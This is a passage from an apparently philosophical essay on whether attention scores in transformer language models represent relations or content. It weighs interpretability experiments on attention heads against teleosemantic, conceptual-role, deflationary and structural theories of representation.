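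It matters that training shapes both how the model computes attention scores and how it uses them. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) describes language models in which the query and key matrices keep their random starting values while training adjusts the rest. The value and output matrices can learn to use whatever those random scores correlate with, but the scores can't adapt in return. Similarly, a hunter can use deer tracks even though deer don't leave them for hunters. Millikan's requirement of cooperation would exclude such scores. Shea's theory might include them if training had produced a successful way of doing the task that relies on one of their correlations.

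### Changing where heads attend

Researchers have to change a model's attention scores to find out whether the rest of the model depends on them. Kamath and colleagues did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku by strengthening or weakening features only inside the QK circuits of chosen heads. This left the value vectors unchanged, so any change in the answer had to come from a change in where those heads attended.

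Kamath and colleagues studied a text that begins "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt", after which the model normally predicts "Sally". Earlier heads mark the first "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle, and this mark raises its attention score in later heads. The researchers picked the heads that contributed most to carrying information from "Sally" to the second "Aunt" and removed the mark from the key side of their QK circuits. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".

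Kamath and colleagues had to change roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this result. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer compensates by starting to attend to it, which researchers call the hydra effect. When they held the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads, which supports this explanation.

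Compensation makes it risky to conclude that a model doesn't use a score just because changing the score has little effect. It may partly explain why the model usually still favoured the right continuation when Timkey and Linzen misdirected four syntactic heads. But compensation also weakens the link between any one score and the model's success, because if a later head can compensate, the model may succeed even if the first head's score was inaccurate.

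A second experiment used a French prompt for the opposite of "petit" (small), which the model normally completes with "grand" (large). Weakening query-side features for "opposite" made "grand" much less likely, and the model began to predict words close in meaning to "petit", such as "peu" and "faible". Weakening key-side features for adjectives had a similar but smaller effect.

In a third example, the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended from the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. The heads that select an option respond to a feature that marks correct answers. Kamath and colleagues weakened this feature on the right option's tokens and added it to a wrong option's tokens, which redirected the model's answer.

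These are case studies of individual prompts, but they show that the scores of the chosen heads together strongly affect what the model does. The effects are also specific, since moving the mark of a correct answer to another option makes the model give a different answer rather than just perform worse.

### Constant attention patterns

Other research suggests that models depend less on their scores than these experiments imply. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace reported that very different attention weights often led to the same prediction, and that weights frequently disagreed with other measures of a word's importance. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether weights explain a prediction depends on what one expects of an explanation, and that the existence of other suitable weights doesn't make the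 model's own weights irrelevant. Both teams worked mainly with recurrent networks, not transformers. The reply seems right on the narrower question of use, because a model that could have made the same prediction with other weights still used the ones it had.

A more direct challenge came from Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* They took transformers that had already been through training, averaged each head's attention pattern over many texts, and made the head use this average for every text. With $A_i$ as the head's pattern on text $i$ and $n$ as the number of texts, the constant pattern is

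$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i$$

Information still moves between tokens, but where it moves no longer depends on the text's content. The researchers tried this on two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, all trained to fill in hidden words. They kept the models' other parameters fixed and trained a small classifier on top for each of six tasks.

Performance fell by an average of only 8%. With constant patterns in half of the heads, there was usually no major loss, and sometimes a slight gain. The averages for the smaller RoBERTa model help to explain this (each task has its own measure, and higher is better):

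| Task | Normal attention | Constant patterns | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Telling positive from negative sentences | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

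Several of these tasks hardly need attention. Finding names needs it, but mostly to gather information from nearby words, which a constant pattern can do. In about 90% of the constant patterns, tokens attended mainly to themselves or their neighbours.

The result is different for judging grammar, where performance fell from 0.47 to 0.31, a relative loss of 34%. Hassid and colleagues put the largest drop on any task at 20%, which can be right only if they mean percentage points. If the scores of syntactic heads help a model on any task, one would expect them to help on this one.

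The losses were also larger on the task that the models had originally learned, filling in hidden words. The logarithm of perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5, so if the logarithm is natural, perplexity was 2.7 to 4.5 times as high. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to the models' specialisation in that task, and they report as support that the rise was only 0.44 for ELECTRA, which had learned to detect replaced words instead. However, ELECTRA was much worse at filling in words to begin with. They may be right about the cause, but the original task is the relevant one for a teleosemantic theory, because any function the scores have comes from training on it. The models that performed best with normal attention also tended to lose the most without it.

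Newer work holds some of the patterns constant during training so the rest of the model can adapt. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) tests this in language models with 124 million and one billion parameters. The method selects heads by how much their patterns vary, fits a constant pattern to each selected head, and continues training. With a quarter of the heads fixed, perplexity rose by less than 1%. In the smaller model, giving those heads constant patterns worked better than removing them.

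A fixed head like this still affects the model's output, but its attention weights don't depend on the text, so they can match a particular fact about the text only by chance. The other three quarters of the heads computed their patterns from the text, so the result doesn't show that language models can work without text-dependent scores.

*Deconstructing Attention* (2025) describes an even more extreme design, in which the queries and keys always come from the same 2,048 tokens of web text, whatever text the model is processing. Every head's scores still vary between pairs of positions and determine how values mix. But if those scores were about any words, they would be about the words in the fixed text, not those in the input.

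### Having an effect and being accurate

The constant patterns show why we need to separate the claim that a score affects what the model does from the claim that the model succeeds because the score is accurate. Baker and colleagues point out more generally that a state's causal role in behaviour doesn't by itself make clear what the state represents. The dispute over what the frog's state represents is an example.

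An accurate score doesn't guarantee success either, because the consumer must also use it in the right way. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of someone who has an accurate map of Toronto but reverses the compass directions when reading it, and so gets lost in a perfectly regular way. This is less of a problem in a trained head, because training adjusts the score's producer and consumer together. As with Revere's lanterns, either code would work as long as both sides followed the same one.

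Changing a score while leaving the text alone tests the first claim. Testing the second also requires changing the relevant fact while leaving the score alone. Take the sentences "Maria phoned Clara because she needed a lift" and "Maria phoned Clara because she had a car". "She" most naturally means Maria in the first and Clara in the second. An experimenter could force a head to favour "Maria" at the last word of both sentences, then measure how well the model predicts what comes next. If this improved prediction in the first sentence and worsened it in the second, the effect would depend on whether the ranking matched the referent. If it improved prediction equally in both, the model would be gaining something else from Maria's value vector. The experimenter would need many such pairs, because any single pair could differ in other ways.

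The multiple-choice experiment supports the second claim less than it seems to. When the heads attend to option A instead of option B, they carry over information about A, so the model answers "A". The answer depends on what the value vectors contain, and the scores only have to determine which of them gets through, as a railway switch determines which train gets through.

In another, more telling experiment, Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and to the same question with "red". Two groups of heads handled the comparison. Concordance heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the colour fitted, and discordance heads did so when it didn't. The features the heads picked up from "banana" differed somewhat between the two questions, but not in a way that explained the different answers. The clear difference was which heads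 attended. When a concordance head attends to "banana", its OV circuit writes a feature for a plausible property into the residual stream, while a discordance head's OV circuit writes one for a discordant statement.

So the later layers respond to whether a head attended, as well as to what it carried. They use attention by a concordance head as a sign that the colour fits. Millikan's requirement would also lead us to expect the two halves of each head to fit each other. If someone swapped the OV circuits of the two groups of heads, accurate scores would produce wrong answers.

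Kamath and colleagues then weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one on the query side of these heads, without changing the word "yellow" in the question. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The scores no longer fitted the question, which still described a yellow banana. The wrong answer is what one would predict if the scores wrongly represented a mismatch. The same kind of pattern had led to the correct answer when the question contained "red" and the features were left alone.

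Switching an answer from "No" to "Yes" took larger changes to the concordance heads than the reverse, perhaps because several heads check different aspects of a statement and all the checks have to pass. Amplifying the output of even one head could reverse an answer, but this is weaker evidence about scores because it also amplifies whatever the head carries.

The concordance heads also seem to check some sums. They attended more from "23" to "5" in "18+5=23?" than from "23" to "6" in "18+6=23?". They responded to a feature for numbers five apart, and there was no clear sign that the model first worked out the sum and then compared it with 23. Kamath and colleagues don't yet know how many kinds of property these heads can check, or exactly what their OV circuits use to produce the features for plausible and discordant statements.

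## Can a score get its content from its role or from our interpretation?

The concordance heads come fairly close to meeting the requirement for a consumer, but for many heads it is hard to say what the consumer is or what would count as its success. Two other kinds of theory don't have this requirement. In functional-role theories, a state's content depends on everything that leads to the state and everything that follows from it, whether or not anything downstream succeeds. Interpretive and deflationary theories start from our descriptions of a system and give its states whatever content helps us predict or explain what it does.

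### Meaning as a place in a network of inferences

The word "and" is a standard example. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, describes how one might specify its meaning through two inferences, from "p" and "q" to "p and q", and from "p and q" back to "p". Any symbol that plays this part in someone's reasoning means "and", whatever it looks like. The role includes the effects the symbol would have in other circumstances as well as those it does have. But the theory has to leave out effects that have nothing to do with meaning, such as the boost that happy thoughts might give a person's immune system.

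The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* raises the related objection that hammers and the word "um" have uses but no meaning. A use-based theory must therefore specify which kind of use determines meaning, and functional-role theorists usually choose use in inference.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that language models have this inferential kind of meaning because they can't memorise all their training text and have to work out, for example, that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. He requires a network of relations that covers a large share of everyday concepts, so a water clock doesn't count as understanding time. A single attention score has no such coverage, but it could still have content as part of a system that does, if it played a role in that system like the role a word plays in a language. None of these works discusses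 attention scores, so what follows applies their theories to a new case.

The score of 2 between "She" and "Maria" results from a dot product and helps determine how much of Maria's value vector the head adds at "She". Every score in every head has this same kind of role. If this role gave the score its content, a score of 2 between two line breaks would have the same content, provided the other scores in its row were also the same. Scores also don't combine as premises do. In "The singer Maria smiled. She", a high score between "Maria" and "singer" and another between "She" and "Maria" don't produce a high score between "She" and "singer". The head computes that score separately, from the query for "She" and the key for "singer".

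Softmax connects the scores in a row, since raising one lowers the weights of the others. A functional-role theorist might compare this to the way "the shirt is red all over" excludes "the shirt is green all over", but the match is poor. Two mentions of Maria take weight from each other just as "Maria" and "Clara" do, although the two mentions don't conflict. A single score therefore seems more like a hammer, which has a function but no content, than like "and", which gets its meaning from its role in inference.

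### The answer-selection head

The scores of one head, taken together, might be better candidates for getting content from their role than any single score. A tick on a form has no meaning by itself, but each tick in a certain column may mean that someone attended a meeting. Similarly, one head's scores arise from particular kinds of match and lead to a particular kind of copying, so as a group they can have a role that other heads' scores lack.

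The head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that selects answers to multiple-choice questions is a good test case. Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions among the texts that activated it most strongly. They compared a quiz with a text that assigns sentiment labels and a dialogue between two speakers. In the quiz, a query-side feature for being about to give an answer interacts with a key-side feature for "correct answer". The other two texts involve entirely different features, but in all three, the query side signals that the model is about to produce something and the key side marks some content as relevant. The OV circuit then copies whatever the marked token holds.

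The head might still be doing three separate jobs that look alike. To check, the researchers multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix maps to a similar direction. The closest ones also mark content as relevant, in many contexts besides quizzes. These features are nearly at right angles to one another in the residual stream, so the model keeps them distinct, but the key matrix maps them to similar directions. A query that matches one should therefore match the others too. The query side showed the same pattern. In the same test on the line-width head, starting from a feature for years, the closest features were all about years.

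This gives some support to a functional-role theory, because it suggests that the scores would play the same role even in cases that never occur. The quiz feature on the query side never appears with the sentiment feature on the key side, but the geometry suggests that the head would attend if they appeared together. An experimenter could test this by adding the sentiment feature to one option in a quiz. If the head attended to that option and copied its letter, "this is the item to produce next" would be a reasonable summary of what its high scores have in common.

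Suppose the model has wrongly marked 1776 as the year the Second World War ended. The head attends to 1776 and copies its letter, and the model answers "A". The high score is true if it means that the model will produce this item next, but false if it means that this is the correct option. On the first reading, the score would nearly always be true, because it helps cause the model to produce the item, and only interference from other parts of the model could make it false. The head's role doesn't favour either reading, because the head copies wrong options in the same way as right ones.

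Block points out that a symbol's actual role includes people's mistakes, so a theory that derives content from role has to specify which connections are correct. In an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone who answers 5 to "57 + 65" may be adding badly, or may be using "+" for a different function that gives 5 for those numbers.

One reply is to extend the role beyond the system. Gilbert Harman, in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, includes relations to things in the world in a concept's functional role. Block also describes "two-factor" theories, which keep the role internal and explain reference and truth with another theory, such as a causal one. On either approach, the head's scores could represent correct options. But they would be connected to those options by correlations and training history, which informational and teleosemantic theories already use, so the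 scores' role inside the model would no longer be the main thing determining what they represent.

It is also uncertain whether the head has a single role. Luger and colleagues "aren't fully convinced" that it does, partly because they examined only a handful of examples. They suspect that the head's matching may depend on many dimensions at once rather than on a few simple patterns. In that case, a phrase like "this is the item to produce next" may leave out most of what determines the head's scores. Other heads may share the job. Kamath and colleagues, who studied the quiz case first, warn that their names for heads describe what the heads do on one prompt and probably not everything they do.

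A separate study of Llama 3 models, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, challenges the idea that the head depends on an earlier mark of relevance. If the question comes after the options, the model can't mark the correct option while reading them, because later tokens can't affect earlier positions. The study tested three combinations of model and question type in which accuracy was above 90% in both orders. Nearly the same heads contributed most to the answer whether the question came first or last. So at least in these models, "fetches the answer" may describe the heads better than "finds the option marked as correct". But the study lists only which heads contributed directly to the answer. The same heads could match different features in the two orders, as Luger and colleagues' head does across different kinds of text.

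### Content as a description that we choose

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs reliably predicts its behaviour. In one of his examples, the designer of a chess program criticises a rival program by saying that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark may be a good guide to how the rival program plays, even though none of its code states this rule. On this view, content belongs primarily to the whole system. If treating a language model as taking "she" to mean Maria predicts how it continues the text, that description is correct whether or not any attention score carries the same content.

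In her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*, Frances Egan denies that any special relation connects an inner state with what it represents. The same state could have had a different content or none. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, presents this deflationary account as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism. Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* starts with a device that adds. If we can map the device's physical states onto numbers so that its outputs are always the sums of its inputs, we can say that the states represent those numbers. Egan sees little point in asking whether they really do, because the description is justified if it captures how the device works.

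On Egan's account, an attention score has "mathematical content" because a head computes the scaled dot product of a query and a key. To explain why computing it helps the model, the account would add facts about what the score correlates with in ordinary text. With these facts and the mechanism, we can explain the model's success without appealing to representation. Egan calls the claim that the score represents "she" as referring to Maria a gloss, an informal description that serves some purpose of ours. One common purpose is to sort the model's runs into accurate ones and mistakes, so a score can be accurate or mistaken only relative to a gloss.

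Which gloss is best depends on what we want to explain. Egan allows that a frog's inner state may mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", depending on whether the scientist is interested in the frog's place in its environment, its survival or the mechanism that catches prey. Similarly, someone explaining how Claude gets quiz questions right could gloss the answer-selection head's high scores as "this is the correct option", while someone studying the head across many kinds of text might prefer "this is the item to produce next". The high score for 1776 is false on the first gloss and true on the second, and on Egan's view there is no further fact about which gloss is right.

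A commenter on Egan's summary objected that scientists can't pick out the relevant correlations without already interpreting the system. Egan replied that scientists do describe what they want to explain in terms of content, but that the explanation itself need not use such terms. Research on attention partly supports her. "The model knows when the war ended" attributes content, but the account of how the head selects "B" would work just as well if researchers numbered the features instead of naming them. Without names, though, Luger and colleagues could hardly have noticed that the features near "correct answer" had anything in common. So the names were needed to discover the mechanism, but this doesn't show that they are part of how it works.

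Egan treats vehicles as real even though their content depends on our purposes, two views that Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call "uneasy bedfellows". To hold both views about attention, we need a way to choose whether the vehicle is a score, a difference between scores or a single term of a score, without first deciding what any of them means. One way is to compare their effects. For example, softmax keeps only the differences between scores, whatever anyone takes those differences to mean.

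### Reading a model's attention from outside

If content only has to serve our purposes, then people who use attention for practical tasks should be able to supply it. Search engines provide an example. They often collect a list of likely documents first and then use a slower program to put them in a better order. Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking*, do the second step by giving a language model the documents followed by the question. With $Q$ as the tokens of the question and $H$ as a set of heads, the relevance of document $d$ is

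$$r(d) = \sum_{h \in H} \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{i \in Q} \sum_{j \in d} w^{h}_{ij}$$

This is the total weight that a question token gives to the document, averaged over the question and added up over the heads. They compared it with asking a model to write out the ranking. The average results on eleven datasets, where 100 would be a perfect ordering of the top ten, were:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
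|---|---|---|
| The model writes the ranking | 46.3 | 43.6 |
| Attention of all heads | 48.5 | 43.0 |
| Attention of heads chosen for each question | 50.5 | 44.9 |

Attention weights clearly carry useful information about relevance, though that may not mean they represent it. Rankings based on attention were better than the models' written rankings, but the comparison is not quite even, because the models wrote their rankings 20 documents at a time while the attention methods covered the whole list at once.

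Attempts to detect unsupported answers have had more mixed results. According to Bouke's *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026), the usual method is to flag a passage when the model gives little attention to its sources. Bouke calls such signals "informative but correlational". *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) trains a small classifier to predict from the share of attention on retrieved documents whether an answer is factual. In *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), which tests summaries of clinical text, only the highest attention weight, and not averages or measures of spread, did meaningfully better than chance for the general-purpose model Qwen3-8B.

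In *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), detectors that used seven attention measurements that take little compute reached F1 scores of 0.50 to 0.64 on three datasets. (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1.) The best language models acting as judges reached 0.62 to 0.76. The attention came from a model that reads the finished answer, and a different model may have written that answer.

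### Why a reader's use is not the model's use

A doctor can learn from a patient's pulse that the patient is anxious, but this doesn't make the pulse a representation of anxiety for the patient. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, Block (1986) distinguishes the inherited meaning of marks on a page, which depends on a reader, from the autonomous meaning that brain states have without one, if they are representations. A search engineer's success with attention weights shows that they carry information that is useful and usable, in the terms of Baker and colleagues, but only experiments on the model itself can show that the model uses it.

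Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, selected eight attention heads for re-ranking passages, using 1,000 questions, each with one passage that answers it and 49 that only look relevant. They then removed the last half of the layers from two models, and the rankings were almost as good as before. Those layers would normally have processed the information these heads fetched, so the ranking depends very little on what the model does with that information.

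The ranking also relies on a number that the model never computes. Tran's group ran each model twice, once with the real question and once with an empty one such as "N/A", and subtracted the second set of weights from the first. This corrects for long documents getting more attention because they have more tokens. In over 4,000 cases, the relevant document was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. With all of Llama's heads and no correction, the relevant document ranked above that longer one only 31% of the time, and the correction raised this to 59%. The uncorrected ranking was wrong about relevance, but the error came from adding up the weights and didn't require any score inside the model to be false.

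An outside reader can also use a pattern that is very unlikely to mean what the reader takes it to mean. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) compares ten correct with ten incorrect answers and finds heads that give more weight to the preceding token when the answer is correct. This difference may help detect errors, but it would be odd to conclude that the weight means "this answer is correct".

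A deflationist can accept all this. She denies that a state has any content "for the model" beyond the descriptions that help us explain it, and she can reply that the objection assumes it does. The engineer's gloss and the interpretability researcher's gloss explain different things. A re-ranking system consists of the model, the sum and a program that sorts the documents, and in that system the sums control the order of the results. Calling them measures of relevance helps to explain why the search engine works. It would be a mistake to use the same gloss to explain what the language model writes, unless experiments showed that the same weights affect its text in the right way.

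This reply seems right about the search engine, and it shows that deflationism doesn't allow just any interpretation. It also turns much of the disagreement back into one about mechanisms. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that the deeper layers of vision-language models attend more to the relevant part of an image than to the rest, even when the answer is wrong. Its title is a gloss in Egan's sense. Saying that the model has "seen" the evidence is useful to someone who wants to locate it in the image. To explain the wrong answer, we would also need to know what the heads copied from that part of the image and what the later layers did with it.

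## Does a score represent a relation between two tokens?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow, its later layers respond to whether a concordance head has attended from the colour to the fruit. A natural reading is that the head's scores represent a relation, namely that the colour fits the fruit. Mallory argues that attention heads let a model use relations between activations to represent relations between things. Giunti and Garavaglia interpret every score formally, but as describing one token rather than a pair.

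### Relations that stand for relations

On a street map, the distance between two dots stands for the distance between two churches. Philosophers call this structural representation, because relations between vehicles stand for relations between things. To put it exactly, let $f$ assign a thing to each vehicle, let $R$ be a relation between vehicles and let $R'$ be a relation between things. The assignment preserves structure if, for all vehicles $x$ and $y$,

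$$R(x,y) \quad\text{if and only if}\quad R'(f(x),f(y))$$

The two relations can be quite different in kind. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain. Each cell fires mostly when the rat is in one location, and cells for neighbouring locations excite each other strongly, so excitation between cells corresponds to closeness between places. In several models of route planning, the brain uses these connections to find a short route to a goal.

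Mallory originally required a one-to-one assignment of vehicles to things, but now accepts, in a reply to Maley in *Structural and Analog Representation*, that two vehicles may stand for the same thing. The change suits transformers, where several positions in a text can carry information about the same country.

Maley and Mallory still disagree about whether a thermometer is a structural representation. The liquid in a thermometer rises with the temperature, and the grey of each point in a black-and-white photograph varies with the brightness of a point in the scene. Maley calls both analog representation, which he treats as the same thing as structural representation. For Mallory, structural representation also requires a computation that acts on relations between the vehicles. On this view, the difference in height between the liquid in two thermometers in different rooms represents nothing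 until a device, such as a fan controller, responds to that difference. An attention head is a device of this kind because it takes two activations and computes how they relate.

This leaves it unclear whether the score itself is a vehicle. Mallory locates the content in the distances between activations. In the map example, the distance between the dots is the vehicle, and the score is like the traveller's ruler reading of four centimetres. But softmax receives only the score. Any later part of the model that uses the relation between the two vectors does so through the score, so the score must at least pass the content on.

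If Maley is right, there is also a simpler relational reading, in which the score works like the column of liquid and rises with how closely two things are related. The query and the key would then not need to represent anything themselves.

An attention score has a very simple format. *What Do Language Models Model?* (Klein, 2025) argues that transformers support at best linear formats for processing, while human language relies on richer ones. *Intro to the Symposium* (Sprevak and Fallon) summarises Klein's view as a contrast between the complex structures that language models can represent and the remarkably simple structure of their own internal formats. The sentence "Lille is in France" has separate parts for the city, the country and the relation. A score has no such parts, and only its place in the grid of scores determines which token plays which role. It could still represent a relation,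 but only with a single magnitude, as a thermometer represents a temperature.

### One property, many points of view

In Giunti and Garavaglia's account, the query for "She" refers to that token, and each entry in the query gives the value of one of the token's properties. A key also starts as a description of its own token. But when the head computes scores, it applies the key to the query, and the key then no longer refers to anything. It supplies a "point of view", which specifies how strongly each property of the query's token implies some further property.

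The query for "She" was (2, 1, 0, 1) and the key for "Maria" was (1, 1, 0, 1), which gives a dot product of 4. Suppose the first entry of a query measures being a feminine pronoun, and the first entry of a key concerns having a link to a woman. "She" is a feminine pronoun to degree 2. Relative to "Maria", the implication from being a feminine pronoun to having a link to a woman has strength 1, so the first entries contribute 2 to the dot product. Relative to "sang", the implication has strength 0, so they contribute nothing. Combining the properties that the key entries concern gives the single property that all the head's scores measure.

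Hotel ratings have the same form. Each guest gives the hotel a different number, but every number is a rating of the hotel, not the guest. We can rewrite any relation between two things as a property that one has relative to the other, so this semantics doesn't rule out a relational reading. But the score's content doesn't include Maria, because only the key's origin connects the score to her name.

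The method depends on giving each entry of a key its own property, but a head's scores don't determine which property each entry gets. In a head without rotary position encoding, applying the same rotation to all the queries and keys can turn every entry into a mixture of the old ones without changing any dot product. The head would attend exactly as before, but its entries would have different properties, and the combined property might differ too. Giunti and Garavaglia can accept this because they leave causal, functional or other theories to explain why an interpretation is the right one. Their semantics describes the form a score's content would take if it had any.

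### When does a model use a correspondence?

Structural correspondences are easy to find. In Williams's example, distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but nobody would say that the frog represents the asteroids. Williams therefore adds two conditions, drawing on Shea. The system's processing must be causally sensitive to the relation between the vehicles, and the system's success must depend on how well that relation corresponds to the relation between the things represented.

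Small differences of colour between neurons fail the first condition because nothing in a brain responds to them. Attention scores pass it almost automatically because softmax responds to every difference between them, although the effect may disappear before it reaches the model's output. It is harder to show that other relations between vectors meet the condition. Williams discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick in which adding one fixed vector to a model's activations made it name a country's capital instead of the country, such as "Warsaw" instead of "Poland" and "Beijing" instead of "China". The addition had no effect in 37% of cases. The model may be using the offset between a country's vector and its capital's vector, but it is not known which component would compute that offset. Attention layers are candidates because they take in two vectors, and the multi-layer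 perceptrons that follow them are also candidates.

The second condition is harder to meet because text has its own structure. Words for similar colours occur in similar sentences, so vectors that match the statistics of colour words will also match the colours to some extent. The match with the colours could then be a side effect of matching the statistics. To test this, Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to fit either the facts or the statistics more closely, and comparing how much each change improves performance. The test needs pairs for which the facts and the statistics differ, such as Australia and its capital, Canberra, since "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney".

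What counts as better performance depends on training. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard yet. If a model were asked for the capital, "Warsaw" would be false but still the most likely next word. Williams counts that answer as a success for a model trained only to predict text, and as a failure for a model fine-tuned on people's ratings of honesty and helpfulness. Chen and colleagues have done roughly half of the proposed experiment. They pushed two models' activations for city names away from the cities' true coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the right country. But they didn't try the same with the statistics of the words, and they scored the answers for truth although both models had learned only to predict text.

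Some philosophers doubt that the notion of structural representation is sound. Marco Facchin observes that the literature contains nearly every possible claim about it, including that structural representations differ from mere indicators and that they are the same. Its defenders want the notion to answer those who would do away with representations, without counting almost everything as a representation. In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga argues that it is not clear the notion can do this on any of its meanings. These doubts matter less for a particular attention head, because we can test both of Williams's conditions whatever we call a state that meets them.

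### The same-set suppression head

The head that attended from "Madrid" to "Messi" is the best available case. Luger and colleagues call its behavior same-set suppression. In sentences like "Lyon, Nice, Tokyo, Lille and Paris are all cities in France", the country token attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time, compared with about 20% for a head that ignored geography.

They also found the pattern in the head's vectors. They computed the head's query for each country in a short neutral phrase and its key for each city in another, subtracted the average country query from each query and the average city key from each key, and measured the cosine between the two. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It averaged −0.47 between a country and its own cities, and +0.01 between a country and cities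 elsewhere. In the residual stream, before the head's matrices act, the mean cosine between a country and its own cities was +0.17. So a country and its own cities, such as France and Lyon, have somewhat similar vectors in the residual stream, and the head turns this similarity into a low score.

Judging by these numbers, the head lowers the scores of French cities rather than raising those of foreign ones. Foreign cities score near zero, so nothing about Tokyo attracts attention from "France". Tokyo receives the most attention because the four French cities score lower. A reduced score therefore corresponds to belonging to the country, and a high score marks only the absence of that relation.

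"City in a country" is too narrow a description of the relation, however. The head attended from "Europe" to "Zambia", the only country in the list outside Europe. It also attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks", but not from "Nets", the team for which Kidd is best known. "The odd one out" describes the attended token in these cases, but not in the text about a trip to Zambia. There "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", was the odd one out, and it attended to a token with Zambian features that fitted the rest of the text. A relation that holds in both directions, such as not belonging together, covers all the cases.

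In the Zambian text, "Ivory" attended to the word "a", which had Zambian features only because an earlier head had attended from it to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian non-profit organisation. There is no match or mismatch between the words "Ivory" and "a" themselves, so if the score represents a mismatch, it is between what the residual streams carry at those two positions, namely Ivory Coast and Zambia. The phrase "a relation between two tokens" is therefore wrong for this head, and an attention plot that labels positions with their words can be seriously misleading.

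A simple contrast between same and different also doesn't explain the size of the weight. Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names. The weight on "a", originally 0.87, fell to almost zero for "Zambia" and its capital, Lusaka, as expected. But for the other 51 African countries, the median was only 0.27. They are all as different from Zambia as Ivory Coast is, so something else must have raised the weight for "Ivory".

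It is not known whether the scores track geography. Countries and their cities constantly appear together in writing, so the head may have learned only which names go together. The scores may also track people's beliefs about where cities are, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is a fine-tuned model. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that fine-tuning redirects representation towards what people believe. Nobody has run Williams's test on this head, but it could separate geography from co-occurrence. Tijuana is in Mexico, but English texts probably also mention it often with the United States. An experimenter could alter Tijuana's key so that the head suppresses it more for "Mexico", or more for "United States", and see which change improves what the model writes.

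That test assumes that the head's behaviour on places affects the output. The 98% result concerns where the head attends, and no experiment yet connects it with the model's success. So far we can say that the head's scores correspond to a relation, with the sign reversed, and that softmax responds to them. The scores meet Williams's first condition, at least within the head, but nobody has tested the second.

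### Dot products and distances

Mallory describes the content as lying in distances between activations, but a dot product is not a distance. The two are connected by

$$q\cdot k \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|q|^2 + |k|^2 - |q-k|^2\big)$$

where $|q-k|$ is the distance between the query and the key. A long key can therefore win over a closer one. In the "She" example, the squared distance from the query is 1 for "Maria", 13 for "sang" and 12 for the full stop. The full stop is closer to the query than "sang" is, yet "sang" has the higher score. In the same-set head, scores even go down as the vectors in the residual stream become more alike.

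This correction to the wording is fair, but it doesn't refute the proposal. Structural representation requires the system to use some relation between vehicles, and distance is only the most familiar one. Each head computes its own relation, defined by its query and key matrices. The same two residual streams can be closely related for one head and unrelated for another, so a model with a thousand heads can use a thousand relations between the same vectors.

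Unlike distances, scores are also not symmetric. The head uses different matrices to turn one token into a query and the other into a key, so swapping the tokens usually changes the score. In a language model that reads from left to right, "She" can attend to an earlier "Maria", but not the reverse.

For most relations that anyone would want a score to represent, this is an advantage. A pronoun refers to a name and the name doesn't refer to the pronoun. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026) builds the asymmetry into its definition of a linearly encoded relation. A relation $r$ between expressions with vectors $e_1$ and $e_2$ is linearly encoded if there are two matrices $L_r$ and $R_r$ such that

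$$L_r e_1 = R_r e_2 \quad\text{exactly when the first expression stands in } r \text{ to the second}$$

A head's query and key matrices could fill these two roles. For vectors of fixed length, the dot product is highest when they point in the same direction, so a head that met the definition would give related pairs the highest possible score. If the sign of one matrix were reversed, related pairs would get the lowest possible score, which is roughly what happens in the same-set head.

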